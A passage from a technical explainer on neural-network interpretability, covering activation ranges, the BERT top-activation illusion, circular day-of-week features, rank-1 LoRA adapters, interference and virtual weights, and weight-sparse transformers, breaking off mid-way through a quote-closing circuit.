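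Gao and colleagues tested the on-or-off reading more generally by allowing each activation in a circuit only two values, ℓ and r. Activations below the midpoint, (ℓ + r)/2, became ℓ, and the rest became r. With values of 0 and 0.2, for example, an activation of 0.05 would become 0 and one of 0.12 would become 0.2. If the circuit still works after this change, the exact sizes don't matter for the task.

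Many circuits could still do their task, though the results were noisy. Other circuits had activations that do not fit two values. One activation in the bracket circuit takes three values, for outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. Some attention keys grow steadily through the text, which makes the head attend more to recent tokens. A person can describe either kind in a sentence, so an activation does not have to be on or off to be readable.

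### Different concepts in different ranges

A polysemantic neuron might be easy to interpret if separate ranges of its activation corresponded to separate concepts. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) argue for something like this in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. Their "neurons" are entries in a layer's output vector, which are residual channels in the models they studied. They ran texts with known topics through four language models and recorded the activations for each topic separately.

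For a given channel and topic, the activations formed something close to a bell curve, and the curves for different topics often had different centers. Haider and colleagues assign each topic the range

mean ± 2.5 standard deviations,

which covers about 98.8% of a bell curve. They then tried to make the models fail on one topic without affecting the others. In one version, they set many channels to zero on every input. In the other, they set a channel to zero only when its activation fell within the target topic's range. They treated half the channels this way in GPT-2 and 30% in Llama 3.2 3B, in the second-to-last layer.

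The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points on a set of news articles with four topics and a set of encyclopedia articles with 14:

| Model and texts | Target topic, whole channel | Target topic, range only | Other topics, whole channel | Other topics, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
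| Llama, encyclopedia | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Using ranges did about as much damage to the target topic as setting whole channels to zero, and less to the other topics. It also did less harm to general language ability. Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.0 to about 8, compared with about 12 when whole channels were set to zero. But the side effects in Llama were still severe, and GPT-2's confidence on the other news topics fell slightly more with ranges than without them.

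Part of the range method's advantage follows from its design. The range contains nearly all of the target topic's activations, so both methods do almost the same thing to texts on that topic. On other texts, the range method changes fewer activations, so it should do less damage whether or not the ranges have a special meaning. The ranges for different topics can also overlap heavily. Two ranges of this width overlap unless their centers are at least five standard deviations apart. At half that distance, one topic's range includes half of the other topic's activations.

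Haider and colleagues also read texts that produced activations at different points along a range. One channel in Llama typically had a medium activation for articles about technology. Articles toward the upper end of its range mixed technology with business, as in a piece about subscription plans for wireless internet, while those toward the lower end mixed it with sports or world news. This gradual change looks more like a single scale on which topics have different averages than a set of separate codes.

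Later layers would also need a way to pick out a middle range. A single weight can't do it, because doubling the activation always doubles its contribution. Several neurons together can. If x is the activation, three ReLU neurons can compute

max(0, x − 1) − 2 max(0, x − 2) + max(0, x − 3),

which is 1 when x is 2 and 0 when x is at most 1 or at least 3. Finding groups of neurons like this would be good evidence that a network uses ranges. Moving an activation from one topic's range into another's and seeing the network change topic would be even better.

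### Ranges in image classifiers

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, examined the whole span of unit activations in image classifiers, not just the highest. They divided the activations of each unit in a layer into five ranges. For each range, they searched for a combination of up to three labels, such as "black or blue or sky", that best matched the parts of the images where the unit's activation fell in that range. The score was the area where the labels and the activation overlapped, divided by the total area they covered. If the labels cover 8 pixels, the activation covers 10, and they overlap on 6, the score is 6/(8 + 10 − 6) = 0.5.

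Some units became more specific as their activation rose. One responded to streets at every activation level, but in increasingly particular settings. Another was labeled windmill, closet and amusement park in different activation ranges. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units by hand and judged about 85% to be polysemantic across all ranges. Mu and Andreas, who looked only at the highest activations, had earlier found 31%.

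These two figures do not show that weak activations are messier than strong ones. A unit passed the new test only if its labels were related across all five ranges, so it had more chances to fail. If each range independently had a 31% chance of failing, 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%, of units would fail at least once. The ranges are not independent, but the calculation shows how much of the increase could come from the stricter test. La Rosa and colleagues also call the judgments subjective, and the labels fit loosely, with an average score of 0.09 in the highest range.

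The weakest activations may have no particular meaning. In the lowest range, 93% of units got generic labels, mostly colors, compared with 37% in the second-lowest range and none in the top two. Units in untrained networks got the same kinds of labels in every range, so the search can give a weak activation a label even when it has no particular meaning. This fits the earlier result that setting most of a language model's weakest neuron activations to zero hardly hurts its performance.

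### Why the strongest activations can mislead

Many studies interpret a neuron by reading the handful of texts that activate it most, but which texts those are depends on the collection the researcher uses. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this with four collections of sentences. BERT is an older language model that reads whole sentences and does not generate text. Like Haider and colleagues, they use "neuron" to mean an entry in a layer's output, in this case one of the 768 in the last layer.

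Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly all asked about the meaning of a song. Among passages from Wikipedia, its top sentences began with dates and described historical events, and in novels they were about people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Each list by itself made the neuron seem easy to interpret. Across four text collections, including these three, the neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each.

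Bolukbasi and colleagues checked how easily such patterns appear. Two people looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top sentences or chosen at random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single neurons and only 14% of the sets chosen at random. They also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, which mix all 768 entries in arbitrary proportions. A clear pattern among the top sentences is therefore no evidence that a neuron is a special unit of meaning in this layer.

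This happens because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so they form clusters, and different collections occupy different regions. Suppose that, for some activation, the highest cluster in the Quora questions is about songs and has a value of 3, while the highest cluster in the Wikipedia passages consists of sentences with dates and has a value of 4. The top ten sentences in each collection will share a theme, even if the network never uses the activation to represent songs or dates. A value of 3 would also look strong among the Quora questions but ordinary among the Wikipedia passages.

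A better check is whether words related to a concept become steadily more common as a neuron's activation rises across its whole range, as they should if the neuron represents that concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested many pairs of a neuron and a word. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of pairs showed a steady rise or fall, but only 7.4% did so in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. Some directions therefore seem to have a meaning that holds across collections, but someone who tested only one collection would expect far more of them.

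This does not refute the recent results on interpretable neurons in the previous section, because those neurons have a privileged basis and the entries that Bolukbasi and colleagues examined lack one by construction. Their warning about narrow collections of text applies to both the neurons and the entries.

### Quantities that need more than one number

Some quantities do not fit on a single scale. If one activation stored the days of the week as 0 for Monday through 6 for Sunday, Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends although they are neighbors. A circle solves this problem by using two numbers. With k counting the days from Monday, each day gets the position

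(cos(360° × k/7), sin(360° × k/7)).

Monday is then at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Moving two days forward always means turning by about 103 degrees, even past the end of the week. Neighboring days are also farther apart on a circle of radius 1, at 0.87, than they would be if the seven days were evenly spaced on a line from −1 to 1, at 0.33, so noise is less likely to cause one day to be mistaken for another.

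Language models contain such circles. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found them by grouping sparse-autoencoder features that point in similar directions. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. Other researchers report that models represent numbers along a helix, a curve that circles while advancing in one direction.

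To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then moved the day's position on the circle to that of another day and replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average. In the early layers, this pushed the models toward the answer for the new day almost as effectively as replacing the whole vector with one from a question about that day. When the researchers tried positions inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answers depended mainly on the angle.

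In this case, a first coordinate of 0.62 could mean Tuesday or Sunday, because the feature takes two numbers to specify. This ambiguity differs from that in the pentagon of features in superposition, since Tuesday and Sunday are values of the same feature.

In a model's circle of the days of the week, points between two days may also have meanings, such as late on Monday. Engels and colleagues found that the phrase "very late on Monday" moved the activations toward Tuesday, and "very early on Monday" moved them toward Sunday. They took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously.

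In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this idea in three models and concluded that the days behave more like seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. When they moved the activation around the circle in equal steps in layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, the output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. This pattern became sharper from layer to layer, which suggests that the network builds it up gradually rather than in one place. When they made the same change in layer 28, near the output, the response was much smoother. A smooth response near the output is therefore weak evidence that a value is graded for the network as a whole.

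The time of day shifted the angle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it by about as much as the time of day did. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change in a direction outside the plane of the circle moved the prediction by one to two hours. The model represents the time of day, but in a different direction.

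An activation's angle on the circle gives the day, which is a discrete value, and its distance from the center seems to represent confidence, which is graded. Gupta and colleagues used sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how likely the wording made each day. As the day became less certain, the activation moved toward the center along the line for one of the two days, rather than around the circle toward the other. Its distance from the center was 21–27% smaller when the two days were equally likely than when one was certain.

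Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays are discrete, so continuous concepts such as colors might behave differently. Part of the step pattern came from the model's scores for the names of the days, although a weaker pattern remained when the researchers excluded those scores.

The researchers' results from ordinary web text show another problem with reading a single coordinate, because the preceding words shifted the positions of all seven days together. The positions for any one day were spread over a typical distance of 0.65 times the circle's radius, which fell to 0.23 after the researchers subtracted this shared shift. The day was still easy to identify from its position relative to the other days in the same context, but the raw value of any one coordinate depended heavily on the rest of the text.

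### Fine-tuning with one number per token

Researchers can also build a graded number into a model deliberately. Fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model, normally changes all the weights. A cheaper method called LoRA leaves them alone and adds a small correction, or adapter, to each weight matrix. In its smallest form, the rank-one adapter, two vectors a and b specify the correction. If W is the original matrix and h is the vector it multiplies, the new output is

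Wh + (a · h) b.

For each token, the adapter computes a single number, a · h, and adds that multiple of the fixed vector b. With a = (1, −2) and h = (3, 1), the number is 3 − 2 = 1, so the adapter adds b. With h = (5, 1), the number is 5 − 2 = 3, so it adds 3b. The adapter has no threshold, so any discrete effect must arise later in the network.

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, added one such adapter to each of the seven main matrices in each of the 64 layers of a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, for a total of 448. They trained the adapters on 1,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning. The adapters had less than 0.03% as many weights as the model but achieved 73–90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning on three tests of mathematics and science. On one of these tests, a set of 500 mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 83.4% to 91.0%,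 compared with 92.2% after full fine-tuning.

So 448 numbers per token carried most of the effect of the new training. Some were easy to describe. One was active on the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write before they reconsider a step, and another on single letters in mathematical expressions. But a language model classified only 22% of the 448 as having one clear meaning, about the same share as for the model's neurons. Ward and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on all 448 numbers together. The same classifier rated 62% of its features, which are combinations of the numbers, as clear.

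The classifier used only the 64 strongest examples for each number, all from the training texts, so the warning from the work on BERT applies to both percentages. The absolute size of an adapter's activation is also arbitrary, as it is for a ReLU neuron. Its sign is arbitrary too, because reversing the signs of both vectors leaves the model's output unchanged. A reader can compare one adapter's activation across tokens, but can't learn much by comparing its size with another adapter's.

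Ward and colleagues also tried to change the model's behavior by adding the adapters' directions to its activations, with inconclusive results. They generally saw a noticeable effect only when they scaled a direction to more than 50 times its normal size, and the model then tended to write "Wait" and backtrack. The effect of a value that far outside the usual range is poor evidence about what ordinary values mean.

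## Reading the weight between two features

A reader who already knows what two features represent should be able to read the weight between them as a rule that applies to every text, like the microinferences that Hinton and colleagues described. Researchers have read such rules in an image classifier. Reading them in language models is harder, because some of the largest weights between features do nothing useful.

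### Weights between neurons in an image classifier

Researchers have long drawn the first-layer weights of image classifiers as small pictures, which is easy because these weights multiply the red, green and blue values of pixels. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) studied the deeper layers of InceptionV1, the classifier with the cat-and-car neuron. A weight between two hidden neurons means little to someone who doesn't know what the neurons respond to, so the researchers showed the weight with pictures of the input each neuron responds to most strongly. They compared these pictures to the variable names an engineer makes up while working out what a compiled program does.

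InceptionV1 applies the same neuron at every position in an image, so the connection from one neuron to another is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. The weights into one car neuron show that it responds to windows above wheels. The meaning of a single weight in such a grid can sometimes be stated in one sentence, for example "a wheel just below this point makes a car more likely."

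Often the two neurons are not in adjacent layers. Voss and colleagues then multiply the weight matrices between them and ignore the nonlinear functions. This can reveal a simpler pattern. For example, one neuron takes its strongest inputs from several detectors that distinguish black-and-white areas from colored ones, and the multiplied weights show that these inputs together detect a lack of color in the center.

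The multiplied weights can also mislead, as they do for neurons that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture. Suppose that a is the amount of fine texture on the left and b the amount on the right, and that a boundary neuron adds up two detectors:

max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a).

Texture on the left, a, changes the sum in a direction that depends on b. When b is 0, raising a from 0 to 1 raises the sum from 0 to 1, and when b is 2, the same change lowers the sum from 2 to 1. Multiplying the weights makes a appear irrelevant, because it gives a total effect of 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0.

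Each neuron has too many incoming weights to inspect them all, so Voss and colleagues generally looked at the largest. They did not know how much they were missing in the many small ones. Later work on language models has given reasons to doubt that the large weights are a reliable guide either.

### Virtual weights in the pentagon

Features in different layers of a transformer have no stored weight between them, so a reader has to calculate a virtual weight, as for two neurons. If one feature adds the vector d to the residual stream and a later one reads the stream along the vector e, the virtual weight between them is

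e₁d₁ + e₂d₂ + e₃d₃ + …,

with one term for each residual channel. The resulting number appears nowhere in the weight file.

The pentagon of five features in two dimensions, from the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, shows what happens when features share channels. That network computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b), so its virtual weights are the entries of U = WᵀW. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, suggest reading it as a very simple circuit whose job is to copy each feature to itself. With arrows of length 1, U is:

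| | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 | From 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| To 2 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| To 3 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| To 4 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 |
| To 5 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 |

Copying needs only the five 1s on the diagonal. The other 20 entries are by-products of fitting five features into two dimensions. Someone who read this table without knowing the task might conclude that feature 1 strongly suppresses features 3 and 4, and look for a reason.

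Training can't remove the by-products, because the network has only 10 stored weights to set 25 virtual ones. By the Welch bound, for n arrows of length 1 in m dimensions, the squares of all the entries in U must add up to at least n²/m, which here is 25/2 = 12.5. The diagonal accounts for 5, so the squares of the unwanted weights must add up to at least 7.5. The pentagon reaches this minimum, and further training could change how the total is spread across the unwanted weights but not lower it.

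One stored weight can serve two features perfectly. Olah and colleagues describe a network that has to double two features but has only one dimension for both. It can store one feature as a positive number and the other as a negative number, and a single weight of 2 then doubles whichever is present. They had earlier assumed that a network in superposition adds together the weights each circuit needs. Here the sum would be 4, which is wrong for both features.

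### Two definitions of interference

Olah and colleagues call the unwanted virtual weights "interference weights" and consider two ways to define them. The first defines interference as the difference between a virtual weight and its ideal value, which is roughly the value it would have if training could set all the virtual weights freely. The second uses ablation, and counts a weight as interference if setting it to zero leaves the loss unchanged or lowers it.

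Both definitions can be applied to the pentagon, with the earlier bias of −0.31. The weight of −0.81 from feature 1 to feature 3 has no effect when only feature 1 is active, because ReLU would return 0 for feature 3 anyway. When both features are fully active, removing the weight raises the output for feature 3 from 0 to 0.69, so the weight is interference under both definitions.

The weight of 0.31 from feature 1 to feature 2 has an ideal value of 0, so all of it is interference under the first definition. But when both features are fully active, the weight offsets the bias, and removing it would lower the output for feature 2 from the correct 1 to 0.69. Because it helps, it isn't interference under the second definition. Helpful overlaps may be common in real networks, whose features often occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that a network can arrange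 correlated features so that their overlaps reinforce the correct readings.

The second definition is easier to apply to a trained network because it doesn't require knowing the ideal weights. But one stored weight contributes to many virtual weights, so no edit to the stored weights can delete just one virtual weight. To ablate one, the experimenter has to write out the virtual weights as a separate, much larger network and delete it there.

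### Comparing networks trained from different random seeds

If a by-product depends on how the arrows happened to be arranged, retraining the network should change it. One run might place feature 3 opposite feature 1, with a virtual weight of −0.81 between them, and another might place them side by side, with a weight of 0.31. The weight from feature 1 to itself would be 1 in both runs.

Olah and colleagues tested this with 100 features in 20 dimensions, each feature active 2% of the time. They trained two copies from different random seeds and compared each virtual weight across the two. The wanted weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights were unrelated across copies. With longer training, the wanted weights agreed perfectly, but the interference weights still did not.

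Agreement between runs is good evidence, but not proof, that a weight is useful rather than interference. In some versions of the experiment, both runs produced the same arrangement of arrows, so their interference weights presumably agreed too.

In this first model, size alone goes a long way toward separating the two kinds of weight. Olah and colleagues wanted a harder case, because an earlier Anthropic study of a one-layer language model had found a feature for base64 (binary data written as letters and digits) whose sensible and senseless weights overlapped in size. They therefore built a network that has to imitate

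y = ReLU(Ax + v),

where A connects 128 features to 128 outputs through only 16 dimensions. The matrix has 16,384 entries, of which only about 205 are nonzero. In the trained network, wanted and unwanted virtual weights covered much the same range of sizes, so no cutoff could separate them.

In *Matryoshka attribution*, a separate group at Stanford (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this behavior, but they had to keep one of the two matrices at its random starting values to do so reliably. They also trained a method to rank the virtual weights by how useful they are in combination. When they kept the highest-ranked weights and set the rest to zero, the loss fell below that of the intact network, as we would expect if many of the discarded weights were harmful.

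Olah and colleagues call their note preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in it. Its main limitation is that the experimenters chose A, so they knew in advance which connections were wanted, whereas nobody knows this for a language model.

### A language model with every virtual weight written out

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a transformer trained on ordinary English text and computer code. The model has one layer, 256 residual channels, 1,024 neurons, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 2.9 million weights. It has no normalization layers, so the virtual weights don't depend on the text.

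They replaced the neurons with 4,096 features from a transcoder trained to imitate the MLP layer. A correction for the transcoder's errors makes the expanded network give the same outputs as the original. Its inputs are the 4,096 tokens and the 1,024 possible positions in the text, which makes 5,120 in all. The virtual weights fall into six families:

| Connection | Size | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
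| Input to logit | 5,120 × 4,096 | 20,971,520 |
| Input to feature | 5,120 × 4,096 | 20,971,520 |
| Feature to logit | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| Input to logit, through attention | 4 heads × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83,886,080 |
| Input to feature, through attention | 4 heads × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83,886,080 |
| Input to input, for attention scores | 4 heads × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104,857,600 |
| Total | | 331,350,016 |

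There are over 100 virtual weights for every stored one. Each entry in a token's stored vector contributes to 4,096 virtual weights in the first family alone, so even explaining every virtual weight perfectly would not give that entry a meaning of its own.

An advantage of the first family is that each weight connects a known token to the score of another known token, so nobody has to guess what the weight's ends represent. If such a weight makes no sense, poorly chosen features can't be the reason.

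### Measuring whether a weight has an effect and whether it helps

Turner and colleagues score a virtual weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how far the model's predictions would shift if the weight were zero:

effectiveness = ½ × average of Var_p(a).

Here a lists the changes that the weight makes to the logits for one token of text, and Var_p is the variance of that list, weighted by the probabilities the model gives to each possible next token. The average runs over about 537 million tokens. The formula uses a variance because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the variance of identical numbers is zero. The result is in nats and approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. For a weight that leads directly to a logit, it simplifies to

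effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p),

where w is the virtual weight, s is the activation at its source and p is the probability of the target token.

Helpfulness is the average change in loss when the weight is set to zero. It is positive if the weight was improving the predictions and negative if it was making them worse. For weights that lead to a logit, the change on one token is

ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))), plus sw if the target really is the next token.

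Some invented numbers show how a large weight can matter less than a small one. Suppose that a certain token makes up one in 1,000 tokens of text, and compare two of its weights:

| | Weight to an implausible token | Weight to a plausible token |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual weight | 3 | 1 |
| Probability the model gives the target | 0.002% | 20% |
| How often the target really follows | Never | 20% of the time |
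| Effectiveness | 0.00000009 | 0.00008 |
| Helpfulness | −0.00000002 | 0.000065 |

The first weight is three times as large, but its effectiveness is about 900 times smaller. It multiplies the odds of a token by 20, which makes little difference if the token remains practically impossible.

Setting the second weight to zero would lower the loss by 0.135 nats in the cases where the model detects that a different token comes next, and raise it by 0.865 nats in the other fifth of cases. A single weight typically helps on some texts and hurts on others, so Turner and colleagues needed up to a billion tokens to determine the sign of its average effect.

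The formula also implies that no weight leading to a logit could be harmful if the model's probabilities exactly matched the true frequencies in every context. A weight can be harmful only if the model's predictions are wrong in a consistent direction, and the more effective a harmful weight is, the larger the error that training has failed to correct.

### Large weights that help and large weights that don't

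The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", a neurotransmitter that appears in some capitalized titles in its training data. The word's last two tokens are "IN" and "E", but the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any logit is the one to "utions". Because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set, this weight makes the predictions worse whenever it changes them.

This weight is readable in the sense that it raises the score of "utions" after "IN". It almost certainly exists because the vectors for 4,096 tokens have to share 256 channels, and it is not a rule about language that the model learned from its data. Other connections usually keep "utions" improbable, and this weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, and the other leading tokens are also plausible capitalized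 endings.

Another experiment by Olah and colleagues suggests why such a weight can grow large. They trained a toy network on two sets of features that never occurred together. Virtual weights between the two sets varied more than those within a set, and some were strongly negative. Training does little to reduce a weight between features that never occur together, because that weight has little effect on the loss.

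For other parts of the language model, a weight's size is a good guide to its effectiveness. For example, one feature activates on Chinese text. Its largest weights lead to the East Asian full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and its most negative weights lead to tokens such as " European". The largest weights do help, and sorting by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes the list.

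A feature for word endings in European languages, especially French, is more troublesome. Its largest weights lead to Arabic-script tokens and are ineffective or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves these weights down, but some harmful weights still rank fairly high, among helpful ones. This happens because effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the predictions, whether or not the change improves them.

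The largest weights in a working circuit can also be misleading. One feature activates on line breaks in blocks of code that declare one item after another. Its weight from the line-break token is small, although a large positive weight there would be an obvious explanation. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but these don't explain why the feature activates, because position affects it both directly and through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel.

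Turner and colleagues found that attention to earlier tokens such as "public" raises the feature's activation about equally at line breaks and at other whitespace. Strong negative weights from the other whitespace tokens then keep the feature off at those tokens. The circuit works mainly by inhibition, and the weights that show this rank first when sorted by effectiveness or helpfulness.

To see how common these cases are, they measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights, chosen to cover the whole range of effectiveness. The least effective weights made almost no difference to the loss. In the middle of the range, some weights were helpful and others harmful. The most effective weights were all helpful, and in every family the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one, while there was no such consistent gap in size.

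### How many virtual weights the model needs

Turner and colleagues then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text the model had not trained on:

| Virtual weights removed | Rise in loss, in nats |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

For comparison, the model's loss is 3.38, and guessing uniformly among the 4,096 tokens would give 8.32. Removing 85% of the virtual weights therefore loses about 1.4% of the model's improvement over guessing. Removing the smallest weights instead did much more damage at every level of removal. This experiment is a stronger test than ablating weights one at a time, because it includes any combined effects.

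Removing the ineffective weights still leaves a network too large for a person to read. The remaining 15% amounts to about 50 million virtual weights, whereas the model stores 2.9 million. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1% of the virtual weights, about as many as the model stores, performance suffered badly.

A better way of choosing weights would probably make little difference. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% helped on average. Some of those results could be noise, but the clearly helpful weights alone made up tens of percent of the sample, which corresponds to tens of millions of weights in the whole model.

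Most virtual weights help very little, however. Turner and colleagues estimate that the most helpful 2.4% account for 90% of the total help, and the most helpful 13.6% for 99%. That 2.4% is about 8 million weights, less than three times the number the model stores. If all 8 million were easy to interpret, having more weights to examine might be acceptable. But finding them would require measuring the helpfulness of every virtual weight, which takes a lot of computation even for this model, and the estimate doesn't account for the effect of removing all the others together.

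The 2.9 million stored weights can produce tens of millions of helpful virtual weights because the virtual weights are not independent, and many of them may express the same rule. For example, if 300 capitalized tokens each make 300 other capitalized tokens more likely, that takes 90,000 virtual weights between tokens. A single weight would be enough if it connected a feature for "the current token is capitalized" to a feature for "the next token is capitalized". Turner and colleagues suspect that grouping tokens this way, such as by language or part of speech, would make the model much sparser.

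Some researchers look for such groupings by splitting the stored weights into simpler parts that add up to the original weights. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has tested whether this separates wanted connections from interference in a network where the interference is known. The method also assumes that the parts add up, and that assumption fails in the example of the single weight that doubles two features.

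### Virtual weights in larger models

Other language models also have large virtual weights that make no sense. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) studied a transcoder feature in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B that activates on forms of the word "all". The tokens with the largest virtual weights to it are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", but none of them activates it. Part of its input comes from a feature in layer 18. The largest token weights to that earlier feature come from "All", "all" and "ALL", as expected.

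Golimblevskaia and colleagues tried to describe features from their weights alone. They kept only connections that were far stronger than the rest, then ran each candidate token through the model by itself to check that it activated the feature. This confirmed a description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. Many of the remaining features respond only in a particular context, so a single token can't activate them, but their weights may still be readable.

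A sensible-looking weight can fail the same check. In Gemma 2 2B, a feature for code that draws charts has a strong connection from an earlier feature for words such as "plots", but those words alone don't activate the chart feature. We can't tell from the weight whether the connection matters inside real code.

Helpfulness would be a better test, but the number of virtual weights grows roughly with the square of the number of features. Ten million features would have 100 trillion possible connections. Turner and colleagues say that their measures do not scale well to the largest models, so researchers will probably have to use substitutes that take less compute, such as how often two features are active together.

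### Whether one can ignore interference weights

Researchers can partly avoid the problem by studying one text at a time. *Circuit Tracing* introduced attribution graphs, which show how the features active on a particular text affect each other and the output. The weight from "IN" to "utions" does not appear in the graph for a text without "IN". But each graph explains only one text, whereas the attraction of reading weights was that they apply to all texts. Gao and colleagues took another approach and trained networks with so few nonzero weights that there is less room for interference.

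Leaving out interference weights seems reasonable for someone who wants to know what a model has learned. A description of the tiny model that included "utions" after "IN" would describe the network's arithmetic accurately but mislead readers about English and about the model's usual predictions.

The case is weaker for someone who wants to rule out dangerous behavior. Olah and colleagues think interference weights probably matter much less than wanted ones for alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), but they are not fully convinced. They also mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail.

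Effectiveness and helpfulness can't resolve this concern, because both are averages over text like the model's training data and can miss rare effects. A large weight between two features that never occur together in such text scores zero on both measures, but it would take effect on any input that activates both.

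## Testing single weights one at a time

Reading virtual weights doesn't explain the stored weights that produce them. Gao and colleagues tried to make the stored weights readable by training transformers with nearly all weights set to exactly zero. Other researchers then removed the nonzero weights one at a time to see which texts each one mattered for.

### Training with nearly all weights at zero

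The method adds one operation to ordinary training. After every step of the optimizer, the software keeps the largest entries of each weight matrix, ignoring their signs, and sets the others to zero. If it keeps two entries out of six, then

(0.40, −0.03, 0.11, −0.27, 0.02, 0.09) becomes (0.40, 0, 0, −0.27, 0, 0).

The optimizer still calculates gradients for the zeroed weights, so a weight can become nonzero again. But it restarts from zero each time and has to exceed the smallest remaining nonzero weight in a single step. Training begins with dense matrices and gradually removes entries over roughly the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. Most of the models have eight layers and 2,048 residual channels.

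A neuron with only a few nonzero incoming weights can read only a few residual channels, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many of them. The limit also gives the channels a special role, because rotating the residual stream would make most of the zero weights nonzero.

One component, a table with one number for each pair of tokens, stays dense. It raises or lowers the score of each possible next token based on the current token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, it holds about 4.2 million numbers. The table stores how often one token follows another, so this information doesn't need to be stored in the sparse weights. Its entries are easy to interpret because each connects two known tokens.

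Making a network sparser without changing its total size makes it worse at predicting text, though widening it while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves its predictions. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. This is partly because scattered nonzero weights make poor use of the chip units designed for dense blocks of numbers. On an H100 chip, those units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and all the other units together perform about 60 trillion. The researchers also had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they doubt that such models will ever match the most capable dense ones.

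A forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls the expense of training a "terrible cost". It defends the method because sparse weights guarantee no interference weights, as long as one treats the neurons and residual channels as the features. That condition holds only partly. Gao and colleagues found that concepts were still somewhat spread over several units, especially in harder tasks, and if a neuron stands for two things, one weight into it can help with the first and interfere with the second.

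### How much smaller the circuits are

To compare sparse and dense models, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of some Python code. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could do the task. They defined the network's nodes as neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel, and its edges as the nonzero weights between nodes.

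The researchers gave every node a switch that, when off, froze the node's activation at its average over the training text. They then trained the switches to keep the task loss low with as few nodes switched on as possible, usually aiming for a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

At the same loss on ordinary code, circuits in the sparse model had about 16 times fewer edges than circuits in the dense one. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers counted edges. They removed only nodes, so if ten neurons in a dense circuit read ten channels, all 100 weights between them count, including any that contribute nothing, while a sparse circuit with the same nodes might have 15. A later replication, described below, counted nodes instead and still found smaller circuits in the sparse models on two of three tasks, with a weaker and less consistent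 difference on the third. Sparse training therefore seems to make circuits smaller, but the factor of 16 depends on the measure.

### The quote-closing circuit

The clearest circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in two steps to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

In the first MLP layer, two neurons turn the opening token into two signals. One shows whether the token opens a string, and the other shows which kind of mark it contains. With strengths of 1 for illustration, the signals are:

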